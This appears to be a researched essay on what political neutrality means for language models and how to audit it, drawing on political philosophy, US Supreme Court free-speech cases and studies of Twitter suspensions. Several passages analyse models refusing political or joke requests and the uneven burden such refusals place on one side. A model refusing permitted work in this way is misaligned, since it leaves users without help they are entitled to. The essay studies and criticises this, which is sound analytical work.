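# Neutrality standards for political bias in language models and how to audit them

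## What political neutrality means and how a model is tested for it

Political neutrality in a language model means, roughly, that the model does not favour one side of a contested political question over the other. Governments, AI companies and researchers all now ask for neutrality, but they do not all ask for the same thing. The underlying question is whether a model that follows a uniform rule can still discriminate against some viewpoints. A viewpoint is a position on a contested political question, such as favouring or opposing a higher minimum wage. A uniform rule is a rule for the model's behaviour that is worded and applied the same way for every viewpoint.

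A rule that is worded the same for everyone can still discriminate. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how an employer who does not want staff in religious clothing can ban all head coverings and cite "safety and hygiene". The ban falls mainly on people who cover their heads for religious reasons, and European law can treat this as indirect discrimination. A rule for a chatbot can work the same way. If the rule makes the model decline a certain kind of request, and one political camp makes most of those requests, then that camp gets most of the refusals. This is an unequal effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Viewpoint discrimination is narrower and means treating speech worse because of the position it takes (in US law, the term covers only restrictions by government). Many unequal effects are harmless, so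 a test for discrimination needs a way to identify the harmful ones.

A model's political behaviour has several sources. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and the model picks up the writers' leanings. Then people rate sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly, which may reflect their own politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that bias from data and raters is often unintentional, though people sometimes introduce it on purpose to shape the output. Finally, a developer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message, and a sentence there can change how the model handles abortion or tariffs without retraining. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political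 Neutrality in AI* (2025) treats every choice made at these stages, about data or about what a good response looks like, as a place where bias can enter.

An audit tests the finished model from the outside. The auditor writes prompts and sends each one to the model several times, because the same prompt can draw different answers. A grader, either a person or another model, then scores the answers against written criteria. The result is a set of differential outputs, which are measured differences between answers to inputs that differ in viewpoint, user or language. An audit can establish that such a difference exists and how large it is, but whether the difference is objectionable depends on the standard the auditor applies.

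### Three meanings of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", their ideas of what makes a life worth living. Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of them know whether they support neutrality, but that there is much confusion about what it means. An AI company is not a state, and an opinion about the minimum wage is not a conception of the good, but Fisher and colleagues think the abstract principles also apply to private developers. The philosophers' distinctions do seem to apply, though the state's duty to be neutral may not.

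Another article titled *Liberal Neutrality*, by Alan Patten (2012), has the most useful framework. It describes policy-making as a state with intentions I adopting a policy P, which it can expect to have effects E. One can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy, or the expected effects.

Joseph Raz gave neutrality of effect a strict definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): a party neutral between two sides "helps or hinders them to an equal degree", and does so for the sake of that equality. Raz used the definition to argue that neutrality is a chimera, while *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes and defends it. One difficulty is the baseline for judging help and hindrance. Uruguay had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but suppose it could have sold both countries a commodity that only one of them lacked. It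 is unclear whether withholding the commodity would have hindered that country or just kept Uruguay out of the war. Another difficulty is fairness, which Raz illustrated with a case from Alan Montefiore. A father stays out of a quarrel between his two children, the older child wins, and the younger one finds this "a very odd form of neutrality".

Following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Patten adds that hardly any policy would meet this standard, because even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers. The standard would be even stranger for a language model. Its op-eds for two opposing sides would have to persuade equally many readers, so it would have to write more persuasively for whichever side had the weaker case or the more sceptical audience.

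Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons for a law. Charles Larmore calls principles neutral when we can justify them without appealing to our own controversial views of the good life, and Kymlicka defends the liberal state along similar lines. A law may then help some ways of life more than others, so long as the reason for it does not rest on a judgement about which way of life is better. Patten objects that this standard counts too many laws as neutral. Legislators who do not know whether the majority's religion is true might still make it the official religion to strengthen the state's authority. The law would meet the standard because their reason does not rest on a judgement about religion, yet establishing a church is clearly not neutral.

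Under neutrality of treatment, Patten's own proposal, the state is neutral when its policies accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever the effects. If it taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%, it treats the two unequally, even if the legislators have no opinion about either and the tax changes nobody's behaviour. But if a town opens a field to any team sport, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if many people want to play softball and too few want to play cricket to make up a game.

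This standard only works if one can measure what the state contributes without looking at the results. Patten gives the example of a philanthropist with two worthy projects, who can give both the same sum or give each whatever it needs to succeed equally. A language model's contribution is easier to measure than most governments' because it is the answer itself. An auditor can count the arguments and warnings in the answer and judge its tone.

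Patten also describes different ways for a state to be even-handed, which have rough counterparts in chatbots. The state can stay out of a matter altogether, as a model does when it declines all political requests. It can provide something that nearly everyone uses, such as a fire service, as a model does when it explains how to register to vote. Or it can give each group its own form of support, such as a skateboard park for some and squash courts for others, as a model does when it writes an op-ed for whoever asks. All of these can count as equal treatment, though they result in very different products.

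### Two standards for a model

Two standards follow from this, with the working labels "equal treatment" and "equal justification". The equal-treatment standard, adapted from Patten, requires answers to be equal in helpfulness, depth and tone when requests differ only in viewpoint. The equal-justification standard, adapted from Larmore and Kymlicka, allows answers to differ between viewpoints only for a reason that the developer would apply in the same way if the sides were swapped. This report does not base a standard on neutrality of effect, although an unequal effect often gives an auditor reason to investigate.

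Equal treatment can be written as a formula. Take a matched pair, two prompts a and b on one topic that are alike except that they take opposing viewpoints (AI companies, Anthropic among them, now test models with such pairs). Let M(a) be the model's answer to a, and let q be the grader's quality score. The standard requires that

E[q(M(a))] = E[q(M(b))]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. The average is there because a model's answers vary by chance. If repeated answers to one prompt average 8.1 out of 10 and answers to its partner average 6.4, the differential output is 1.7, and the auditor then has to ask whether chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

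The score q combines several aspects of quality, so it depends on how they are weighted. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, defines a system as neutral only if values outside its own aim play no part in its results, and argues that no search engine can meet this definition. Search engines aim at relevance, which has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how salient its subject is. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much weight each dimension should get, so some other value has to. The quality of a political answer also has several dimensions with no fixed weights. If one op-ed is thorough but grudging in tone, and its partner is thin but warm, their total scores depend on weights that somebody chose. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by reporting help, depth and tone separately.

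Equal justification concerns the reasons for a difference in treatment, so a score cannot settle whether a model meets it. Suppose the model treats request a worse than request b. The developer has to name some feature of a, other than the side it takes, that explains the difference. The swap test checks whether b would get the worse treatment if b had that feature and a lacked it. If not, the stated reason is at most part of the real one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) appeals to John Rawls's related idea that people should choose principles without knowing which position in society will be theirs.

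Suppose a model writes two op-eds, one for a higher minimum wage and one against. The first is full length and uses good sources. The second is half as long and opens with a paragraph about the hardships of low-paid workers. This violates the equal-treatment standard. The developer might reply that any article about wages should mention the people affected. But then the first op-ed should open with the workers whose hours an employer might cut, and it does not. The developer's reason therefore fails the swap test, and both standards require two op-eds of equal quality.

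Suppose a model is asked for two essays, one arguing that a well-tested vaccine is safe and one arguing that it is dangerous. Under equal treatment, the essays should be equally helpful and equally confident. Under equal justification, the model may add a correction to the second essay, or decline to invent evidence for it, because it should not present as fact what the evidence contradicts. The test is whether the developer would apply the same reason if the trials had shown serious harm. Because a developer can easily say yes to a hypothetical question, a stronger check is to find real false claims that are popular with the opposite political camp and see whether the model corrects those just as readily.

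Equal justification permits the difference here but does not require it. A model could also write the essay as requested and leave the reader to judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) counts false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure of neutrality, but it also counts refusing to argue a perspective that the user requested as a failure. People disagree about which matters more when a model can't avoid both, and about who decides what the evidence shows. The second disagreement matters less for the minimum wage, since much of that debate is about values, which evidence can't settle.

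A biased policy can pass the swap test if the reason for it is that one side is more popular. Legislators who favour the majority's religion for the sake of public order can truthfully say that they would have favoured the other religion had it been larger. By the same logic, a company could have its model flatter whichever party most of its customers support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a possible fix, which is to forbid the state to promote some permissible views over others, even as a means to a neutral end. Applied to a model, this means that a reason should concern the request or the answer, such as whether a claim is true or whether a text incites violence, and never the popularity of the side.

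It seems sensible for an audit to start from equal treatment and leave the developer to justify any departure. In the tradition of non-discrimination law that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe, unequal treatment on a suspect ground counts as wrong until someone shows that it rests on objective and fair reasons. For example, a school may require a language teacher to speak the language. Patten similarly regards neutrality as a weighty duty that other considerations can sometimes override.

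### Impossible, but a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible in theory. They say that every response to a political topic takes some position, and that even doing nothing favours the stronger side. In their view, the centre between left and right is itself a political position, and the ideal of neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They add that no one could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. On technical grounds, they argue that models learn from biased data and biased raters, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a specific answer.

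These arguments apply to different kinds of neutrality and different tests. The lack of a centre is a serious problem if a model has to say what the minimum wage should be, but it matters much less for the pair of op-eds, which the grader only compares with each other. Uncertain consequences are a problem for neutrality of effect. Hidden intentions are a problem for neutrality of justification, though the swap test partly avoids this by comparing how a stated reason is applied across cases. Patten has a persuasive reply to the objection that neutrality itself rests on values, which is that people are often neutral for reasons that are not neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. The technical argument holds up best, and it is why an audit has to average over many answers.

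Fisher and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that neutrality of justification may be possible if one accepts that it rests on specific values such as tolerance.

For the rest, they propose approximating neutrality, and they cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But on Iwasa's reading, Raz denied that a state could even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. Iwasa illustrates the difficulty with numbers. If two citizens want –4 and 6 units of some good, the state can supply 1, which is five units away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state can make the distances nearly equal in proportion by supplying 1,000 units, but nobody wants that many. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every political question is very even-handed but not much use.

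Fisher and colleagues acknowledge such drawbacks and describe eight techniques that apply to single answers, whole systems or the range of available models.

| Level | Technique | What happens | A main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Users get no help, and one-sided refusals bias the system as a whole |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | Stating the current budget share can look like endorsing it |
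| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may gain false credibility |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently across users and political topics | Answers ignore what a particular user needs |
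| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | Users see less of opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias may still be swayed |
| Range of models | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings coexist | Contradictory answers confuse people, and few developers disclose leanings |

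Uniform neutrality comes closest to the equal-treatment standard. A model that meets it gives equally informative answers about where to register to vote in liberal and conservative states, and expresses similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Reflective neutrality is harder to audit because a model that agrees with whoever is talking may pass a test meant to detect fairness by writing equally warm and thorough answers to both halves of a matched pair.

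Fisher and colleagues also tested their answer-level categories on models. They put 150 political opinion questions in 20 formats, for 3,000 prompts in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. These models are now old, and the method deserves some caution because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and came out closest to what the researchers wanted. Human checks of 15 answers per dataset reached 75% agreement.

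### From quizzes to prompts

Earlier, researchers mostly gave models quizzes written for people. The most popular was the Political Compass Test, which converts agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into a position on a political map. Early studies reported left-liberal leanings, but *Beyond prompt brittleness* pointed out that nobody yet knew whether these would survive a change of wording, and often they did not. Wright, Arora and colleagues, in *LLM Tropes*, collected 156,000 answers to the 62 propositions because a model's stance could vary greatly with the prompt. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave different answers when they could write freely instead of having to pick an option. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that phrasing and fine-tuning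 (extra training on a chosen set of texts) could both change the score significantly. Fine-tuning on politically rich texts did not shift the score differently from fine-tuning on neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures a model's politics. Even a stable quiz score would be weak evidence of the help people get when they ask for an op-ed.

Later tests therefore look at answers to realistic requests. Goldfarb and colleagues treat neutrality as a property of the prompt and the response together. Their experts, drawn from fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis, settled on a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type. It has separate rules for factual questions, instructions to argue one side, questions with a false premise or a pejorative framing, and questions about what society should do. A model can argue one side on request and still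 pass, but it fails if it steers the user on a "should" question. Many of the rules come with a substitution test, similar to the swap test, and the flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality".

People can apply such rules with fair consistency. Two experts independently judged about 160 responses, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers had set 0.67 as the minimum. The experts agreed less on whether a failing answer leaned left, right or neither, at 0.65, just short of that minimum. An AI grader calibrated on the experts' labels matched their verdicts on neutrality well, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Two experts are a small panel, and the researchers acknowledge that another panel might have set the boundaries differently.

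Goldfarb and colleagues think that outsiders should run these audits. They argue that companies cannot credibly grade their own products and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. Goldfarb and colleagues work with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. They publish their standards but keep the test prompts secret so that developers cannot tune a model to pass. This secrecy also prevents anyone else from rerunning the audit on the same prompts.

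## Two Supreme Court cases on rules that restrict every side

The US Supreme Court has ruled in two cases, one over a student magazine and one over a rock band's name, that a rule restricting every side of an argument can still discriminate between viewpoints. In two others, it found rules neutral even though they seemed to burden some speakers more than others. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, binds governments and not companies, so these rulings don't limit the rules a developer may give its chatbot. They are useful as analysis because the judges had to explain what was wrong with rules that looked even-handed.

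In both cases the government withheld a benefit, money for printing from the magazine and trademark registration from the band, but did not ban either from speaking. A chatbot's refusal is similar, since the user can still write the text without the chatbot.

### A student magazine and a rock band

*Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) concerned *Wide Awake*, a Christian magazine that Ronald Rosenberger co-founded at a public university. The university paid the printing costs of many political, cultural and ideological student groups but refused to pay this magazine's. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Rosenberger v. Rector & Visitors of the University of Virginia*, Rosenberger's group was not asking for special treatment, because the university funded other groups whatever their opinions. The Court ruled for the magazine by five votes to four. The Free Speech Center's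 *Rosenberger v. Rectors and Visitors of the University of Virginia (1995)* summarises the ruling as barring viewpoint discrimination when a university decides which publications to fund.

The dissenters thought the university had left a whole subject out of its programme without taking a side on it, because its rule excluded advocacy against religion as well as advocacy for it. On their reading, an atheist magazine would have been excluded just as *Wide Awake* was. The majority replied that silencing several voices does not keep a debate fair, because "the debate is skewed in multiple ways".

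The disagreement depends on how one defines the subject. If the subject is religion itself, excluding both believers and atheists closes it to everyone. But students also argue about divorce, war and poverty, some from religious premises and some from openly atheist ones. If both groups lose their funding, the remaining magazines will be those that discuss divorce without bringing God into it. The majority's position seems right to me for subjects like these, though less obviously so for a debate about whether God exists.

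The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a model declines to write anything "ideological" but will write a policy brief that weighs costs and benefits. It will still help people who think in those terms, but not socialists or libertarians who argue from first principles.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion in *Rosenberger*, quoted its line about skewed debate 22 years later in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). Simon Tam was the lead singer of The Slants, an Asian-American band whose name is a slur that the band hoped to "reclaim". Tam applied to register the name as a trademark. Registration is optional but brings legal advantages, such as evidence of ownership in court. The Patent and Trademark Office refused because federal law barred marks that may "disparage" people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols. Under the office's test, a mark was disparaging if a substantial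 part of the group it referred to would find it so, even if most of the group would not. The applicant's good intentions or membership in the group made no difference.

The government defended the ban as neutral because it covered insults to anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, accepted that the ban applied equally to marks that "damn Democrats and Republicans, capitalists and socialists". He still called it viewpoint discrimination, a term the Court uses broadly, because "Giving offense is a viewpoint." He pointed out that the ban would even cover "Down with racists" and "Slavery is an evil institution", and called it "a happy-talk clause".

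Kennedy, writing for the other four justices, asked whether the government had singled out some messages within the relevant subject for disfavour because of the views they expressed. Here the subject was people, institutions, beliefs and national symbols, and the office would register a kind or harmless mark about them but not a derogatory one. Stopping all sides from criticising their opponents therefore made the law "more viewpoint based, not less so". Kennedy added that, by the government's logic, a law would be neutral if it let people praise public officials but not condemn them. Such a law would protect officials of every party equally but favour them over their critics.

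The government also argued that it had nothing against Tam's own views and had considered only how the audience would react. Kennedy answered that a burden on speech based on audience reaction is government hostility "in a different guise", since officials still decide which messages count as offensive. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to avoid whatever raters find offensive may have no opinion about a joke, but the model will learn the raters' sense of which targets deserve protection.

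A ban on slurs arguably restricts only the manner of speaking, because a person can oppose any religion or party without using one. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow ban, but the trademark law was much broader and covered plain criticism of institutions and beliefs. Kennedy would probably reject even a narrow ban, because in his view the First Amendment also protects the right to argue for a position in the way the speaker chooses. A company can reasonably be less strict than Kennedy and distinguish abuse from criticism, provided that it draws the line in the same place for every target.

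### Unequal effects that the Court accepted

In 2007 Massachusetts created a 35-foot buffer zone around abortion clinics. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) lists the people who could enter as government officials, clinic employees, patients, and anyone passing through on the way to somewhere else. Eleanor McCullen, who regularly tried to talk women out of abortions outside a Boston clinic, was not on the list. McCullen and others could still hold up signs, pray aloud and use amplifiers from outside the zone, but they lost the chance to talk quietly with a patient at close range, which was how they preferred to persuade people.

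In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court found the law neutral as to content, even though the zone clearly made things harder for one side. The Free Speech Center's *McCullen v. Coakley* notes evidence that the zone had obstructed direct conversations with women seeking abortions. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McCullen v. Coakley* sets out the Court's reasoning. Whether someone broke the law depended only on where they spoke, whatever they said. The law did not lose its neutrality "simply because it may disproportionately affect speech on certain topics". And the state could justify it by pointing to blocked entrances and congested sidewalks, without referring to what anyone said.

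The exemption for clinic employees was harder to defend. McCullen's side alleged that supporters of abortion rights surrounded patients and made noise to drown out the counsellors, and that clinic staff stood around in the zone when no patients were present. A lower court replied that the staff worked for a private organisation and that the state had not approved any such behaviour. The Supreme Court was more open to the complaint. Faegre Drinker reports that the Court found no suggestion in the record that clinics authorised their employees to speak about abortion inside the zone, but said that if a clinic did, this would support a challenge to the zone there.

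Not all the justices accepted that the law was neutral. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, complained of an "onward march of abortion-speech-only jurisprudence", according to the ABA Journal's *35-foot buffer zone for abortion-clinic protests violates First Amendment, SCOTUS rules*. The complaint has some force, because a rule that applies only outside abortion clinics will mostly affect speech about abortion, and the legislators must have known this.

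All nine justices still agreed that the law was unconstitutional. *McCullen v. Coakley*, a summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that the zone burdened substantially more speech than the state's aims required. So a rule can be neutral between viewpoints and still be bad, as with a rule that a chatbot must refuse every political question.

In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), also a trademark case, Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" for shirts and hats, a reference to an exchange in a 2016 primary debate. The trademark office refused under a different clause of the same law, one that bars marks that name a living person without their written consent. The Supreme Court held that this clause does not discriminate by viewpoint, because it applies whether the mark flatters the person, criticises them or does neither.

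Elster replied that people consent more readily to flattery than to mockery. The Court agreed that a neutrally worded law can discriminate in practice, but it did not think this one did. People may refuse consent to a friendly trademark too, perhaps because they dislike the product or don't want others to profit from their name. The Court also noted that the trademark office had turned down "Welcome President Biden", "I Stump for Trump" and "Obama Pajama".

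These examples show that officials applied the clause to friendly marks as well as hostile ones. They don't show that both kinds fail equally often, and they probably don't, since few politicians would consent to a mark that mocks them. Testing Elster's claim would require comparing how often people consent to each kind. But even a large gap might not have changed the result, because it would come from the choices of the people named rather than from a government preference. The Court called its decision narrow and upheld the clause largely because of a long tradition of restricting names in trademarks, so the case is most useful for its account of viewpoint neutrality.

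### What to look for in a rule

Together, these decisions suggest looking at what a rule restricts, why it was adopted, and whether its exceptions favour a side, though the Court has not set these out as a checklist.

We can tell what a rule targets by asking what someone must know to enforce it. A police officer could enforce the buffer zone without hearing what anyone said. A trademark examiner applying the names clause has to read the mark, but only to see whether it names someone. An examiner applying the disparagement ban had to decide whether the mark was hostile, so the outcome depended on the attitude it expressed.

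The reason for a rule matters because some reasons are themselves objections to a kind of opinion. Blocked entrances are a problem whatever the people blocking them believe, but the disparagement ban existed largely to prevent offence. Officials who refused insults to Democrats could honestly say that they would refuse the same insults to Republicans. The ban therefore passes a swap test between the parties, but it fails one between a critic and an admirer of the same party. An auditor has to consider more than one pair of sides before deciding that a reason is neutral.

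The example of the clinic employees shows that auditors need to check how exceptions work in practice as well as how they are written. The analogy with government is weakest here, because a developer both writes the rule and trains the model that applies it. Massachusetts could say that it did not control what clinic staff did, but a developer can't say the same if its model makes exceptions for one side.

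An unequal effect is not on this list because, under *McCullen*, it does not by itself make a rule discriminatory. Researchers can still measure unequal effects, as they have for misinformation rules on social media.

### Three rules for a model

The legal position depends on who imposes the rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, imagines a law forbidding AI to make negative statements about the president but permitting positive and neutral ones. Sunstein considers the law plainly unconstitutional because it would violate the rights of the people who use the AI, even if the AI has no rights of its own. A company that voluntarily adopted the same rule would not violate the First Amendment, and might be able to claim its protection, since Sunstein thinks a company that produces AI could count as the speaker. What the government may demand when it buys AI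 is a separate constitutional question. The rule would favour the president's supporters whoever imposed it, so the same analysis can be applied to rules that companies choose for themselves.

A rule that a model must refuse all disparaging jokes is very close to the trademark ban and has the same fault. The model must decide whether a joke is hostile to its target, and the usual reason for the rule is to avoid offence. The rule burdens critics more than admirers, and it burdens people whose politics consists largely of attacking something, such as the government, banks or universities. It also burdens people like Tam, who use an insult about their own group for a friendly purpose.

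An audit could easily miss this. If the auditor asks for a joke mocking Democrats and a joke mocking Republicans, and the model refuses both, the matched pair shows no difference. To find the difference, the auditor has to ask for a mocking verse and a flattering verse about the same senator. Exceptions can add a second bias. A developer might allow jokes about the powerful but leave the model to decide who is powerful. Conservatives might name university administrators and progressives might name oil executives, and a model that accepts only one of these answers favours a side.

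A developer who mainly wants to protect individuals could instead have the model refuse all comic verse about named private citizens. Like the names clause, this rule would apply whether the verse was flattering or not. It is probably too restrictive, because it would also block a comic birthday poem for a colleague. A ban on slurs and threats would restrict users much less.

The rule "never endorse a candidate" is much easier to defend. It prohibits an act, recommending a vote, whichever candidate the model would have recommended. A developer can also give a reason unrelated to the candidates, which is that one company's product should not tell millions of people how to vote.

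A rule that bars a model from endorsing candidates must also bar it from opposing them. Otherwise, in a two-person race, the model could endorse one candidate by calling the other unfit for office. The rule should apply only to what the model says in its own voice. In *Matal*, the Court rejected the idea that registered trademarks express the government's views, noting that the trademark office had registered both "Abolish Abortion" and "I Stand With Planned Parenthood". Similarly, a model that writes campaign speeches for anyone who asks is not endorsing every candidate. If the rule barred these speeches but allowed essays urging people not to vote, it would favour abstention over voting for anyone.

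Even a well-worded version of the rule burdens some views. Little-known candidates lose a recommendation that might have helped them more than it would help a famous rival, but the Court tolerated this kind of unequal effect in *McCullen*. People who think that one candidate is a danger to democracy will regard the model's silence as a failure. That objection is harder to dismiss, but an exception for dangerous candidates would need a definition of danger that the developer would apply to either party, and the parties disagree about what counts as dangerous.

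**Always adding the other side** means that the model writes what the user asked for and then appends the opposing case. This rule burdens anyone who wants to persuade, even though it looks neutral because op-eds for and against a higher minimum wage would both get a rebuttal. An op-ed that ends with the opposing case undercuts its own argument. Kennedy's point about presenting an argument in the way the speaker chooses applies here. The Court also observed in *Matal* that the government did not have to balance its Second World War enlistment posters with posters urging people not to enlist. That observation concerned the government's own speech, but it shows that a speaker can advocate openly without having to supply the reply.

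The rule also treats positions differently depending on how they fit into a debate. Applying it to a well-supported factual claim creates a false equivalence, which Goldfarb and colleagues count as a failure of neutrality. A proposal to replace the minimum wage with a basic income fits neither side of the usual argument, so the model has to choose whether to present "the other side" as a defence of the minimum wage or a case against any support at all.

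The biggest problem is the implicit exception for claims that have no other side. No developer wants a rebuttal after the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun, so the model has to judge which claims are contested. If one camp's assumptions are presented as common sense in its training data, the model will add rebuttals to the other camp's op-eds but not to the first camp's. The written rule would still be the same for both camps, so an auditor would find the bias only by checking which requests trigger a rebuttal.

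## One misinformation rule with unequal results

In the months after the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter suspended supporters of Donald Trump far more often than supporters of Joe Biden. Many conservatives see gaps like this as proof of bias. In "Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions" (*Nature*, 2024), Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues tested whether the gap could instead reflect differences in how the two groups behaved.

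### Suspensions and low-quality links

The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

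The researchers also looked at the news each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). By these ratings, people in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as people in the Biden group.

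If fact-checkers lean left, their ratings could contain the same bias the study was looking for, so Mosleh and colleagues also had laypeople rate the sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* describes the panel as a nationally representative sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality links by the panel's ratings, even when only its Republican members' ratings were counted. The panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail relatively high, as it did The New York Times, and put obscure sites such as Before It's News at the bottom, so it was not simply marking down conservative outlets.

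The researchers then simulated a policy that takes no account of politics. Each time a user shares a low-quality link, there is a 1% chance of suspension, so a user who shares n such links faces a total risk of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

*Researchers Confirm*, an enthusiastic write-up on the technology blog Techdirt, quotes the finding that the policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users. The formula helps explain why this ratio is lower than four. Someone who shares 10 bad links has a 9.6% risk of suspension, and someone who shares 40 has a 33% risk, about three and a half times as high. The ratio between risks shrinks further among heavy sharers because nobody's risk can exceed 100%.

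The simulated ratio is also well below the real one of 4.4. The remainder should not be attributed to bias, because the simulated ratio depends on the 1% that the researchers chose and the simulation covers only one offence. Twitter had other reasons to suspend people. The Trump accounts had a higher estimated likelihood of being bots. David Broniatowski of George Washington University also notes in Jackson (2025), *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts affiliated with the QAnon conspiracy movement after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The simulation shows that a neutral policy can produce a large gap, but it does not establish that a neutral policy explains the whole gap on Twitter.

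### What the study leaves open

Unequal outcomes therefore don't prove biased enforcement. David Rand, one of the researchers, applied a swap test to the study's conclusion when he told MIT Sloan that the "basic point would be the same" if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

But the study does not prove that enforcement was fair either. Reason points out that we still don't know exactly why Twitter suspended these users. Moderators could have been stricter with one side, and the difference in behaviour would have helped hide it. There is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. A chart caption from the study, which Iyer (2024) reproduces in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, describes political orientation as "not a unique predictor" of suspension. Presumably this means politics added little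 once the researchers knew a user's other characteristics. However, statistical models have trouble separating the effects of politics and behaviour when the two are so closely correlated. Bias could also have favoured Trump supporters. Techdirt maintains that both Twitter and Facebook relaxed their rules for them to avoid looking unfair.

Broniatowski and colleagues found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones, but also apparently removed some pro-vaccine content. Broniatowski interprets this as flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

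A more common objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as low quality. Using a lay panel largely addresses the concern that the raters were partisan, but the panel rated whole sites rather than individual stories. Users were therefore marked down for sharing true stories from disreputable sites but not for sharing false stories from respectable newspapers.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided this problem by studying Community Notes, a system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. X's algorithm accepts a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Of 19,569 helpful notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more overall.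 If Democrats had been quicker to complain, the algorithm should have filtered out many of the extra complaints, but Republicans' share was larger among the helpful notes than among all proposed notes (60%).

Agreement between the parties is an attractive test of falsehood, but in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, Rand warns that politically contentious falsehoods are harder to label when a note needs support from both sides. A platform that relied on this test alone would leave a falsehood unlabeled whenever one party was attached to it strongly enough.

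A platform can choose a rule unfairly even if it enforces the rule equally. Suppose a platform polices false claims about vaccines and climate change but ignores exaggerated claims about the dangers of nuclear power, which have traditionally been more popular on the left. Even if its moderators applied the policy perfectly, the choice of topics would favour one side. Mosleh and colleagues tested whether a given rule would have unequal effects. No such test can show whether the platform would have adopted the same rule if the other side had been the main offender.

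### Which reasons count

Mosleh and colleagues defend the unequal effect by arguing that reducing misinformation and bots are "legitimate and necessary goals" for a platform. (They also note that political orientation is not a protected class in US law.) The equal-justification standard requires this kind of argument, but the standard is usable only if it defines which reasons count. For a language model, the obvious candidates are evidence, law and risk of harm.

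Evidence is the most straightforward justification for treating viewpoints differently, as with the vaccine essays. Law can be an unreliable justification, because a law can itself discriminate between viewpoints. If a country banned AI from criticising its president, as in Sunstein's example, a developer might have to comply, but that would not make the model's answers neutral. Legal compliance justifies different treatment only if the law would apply equally to the other side.

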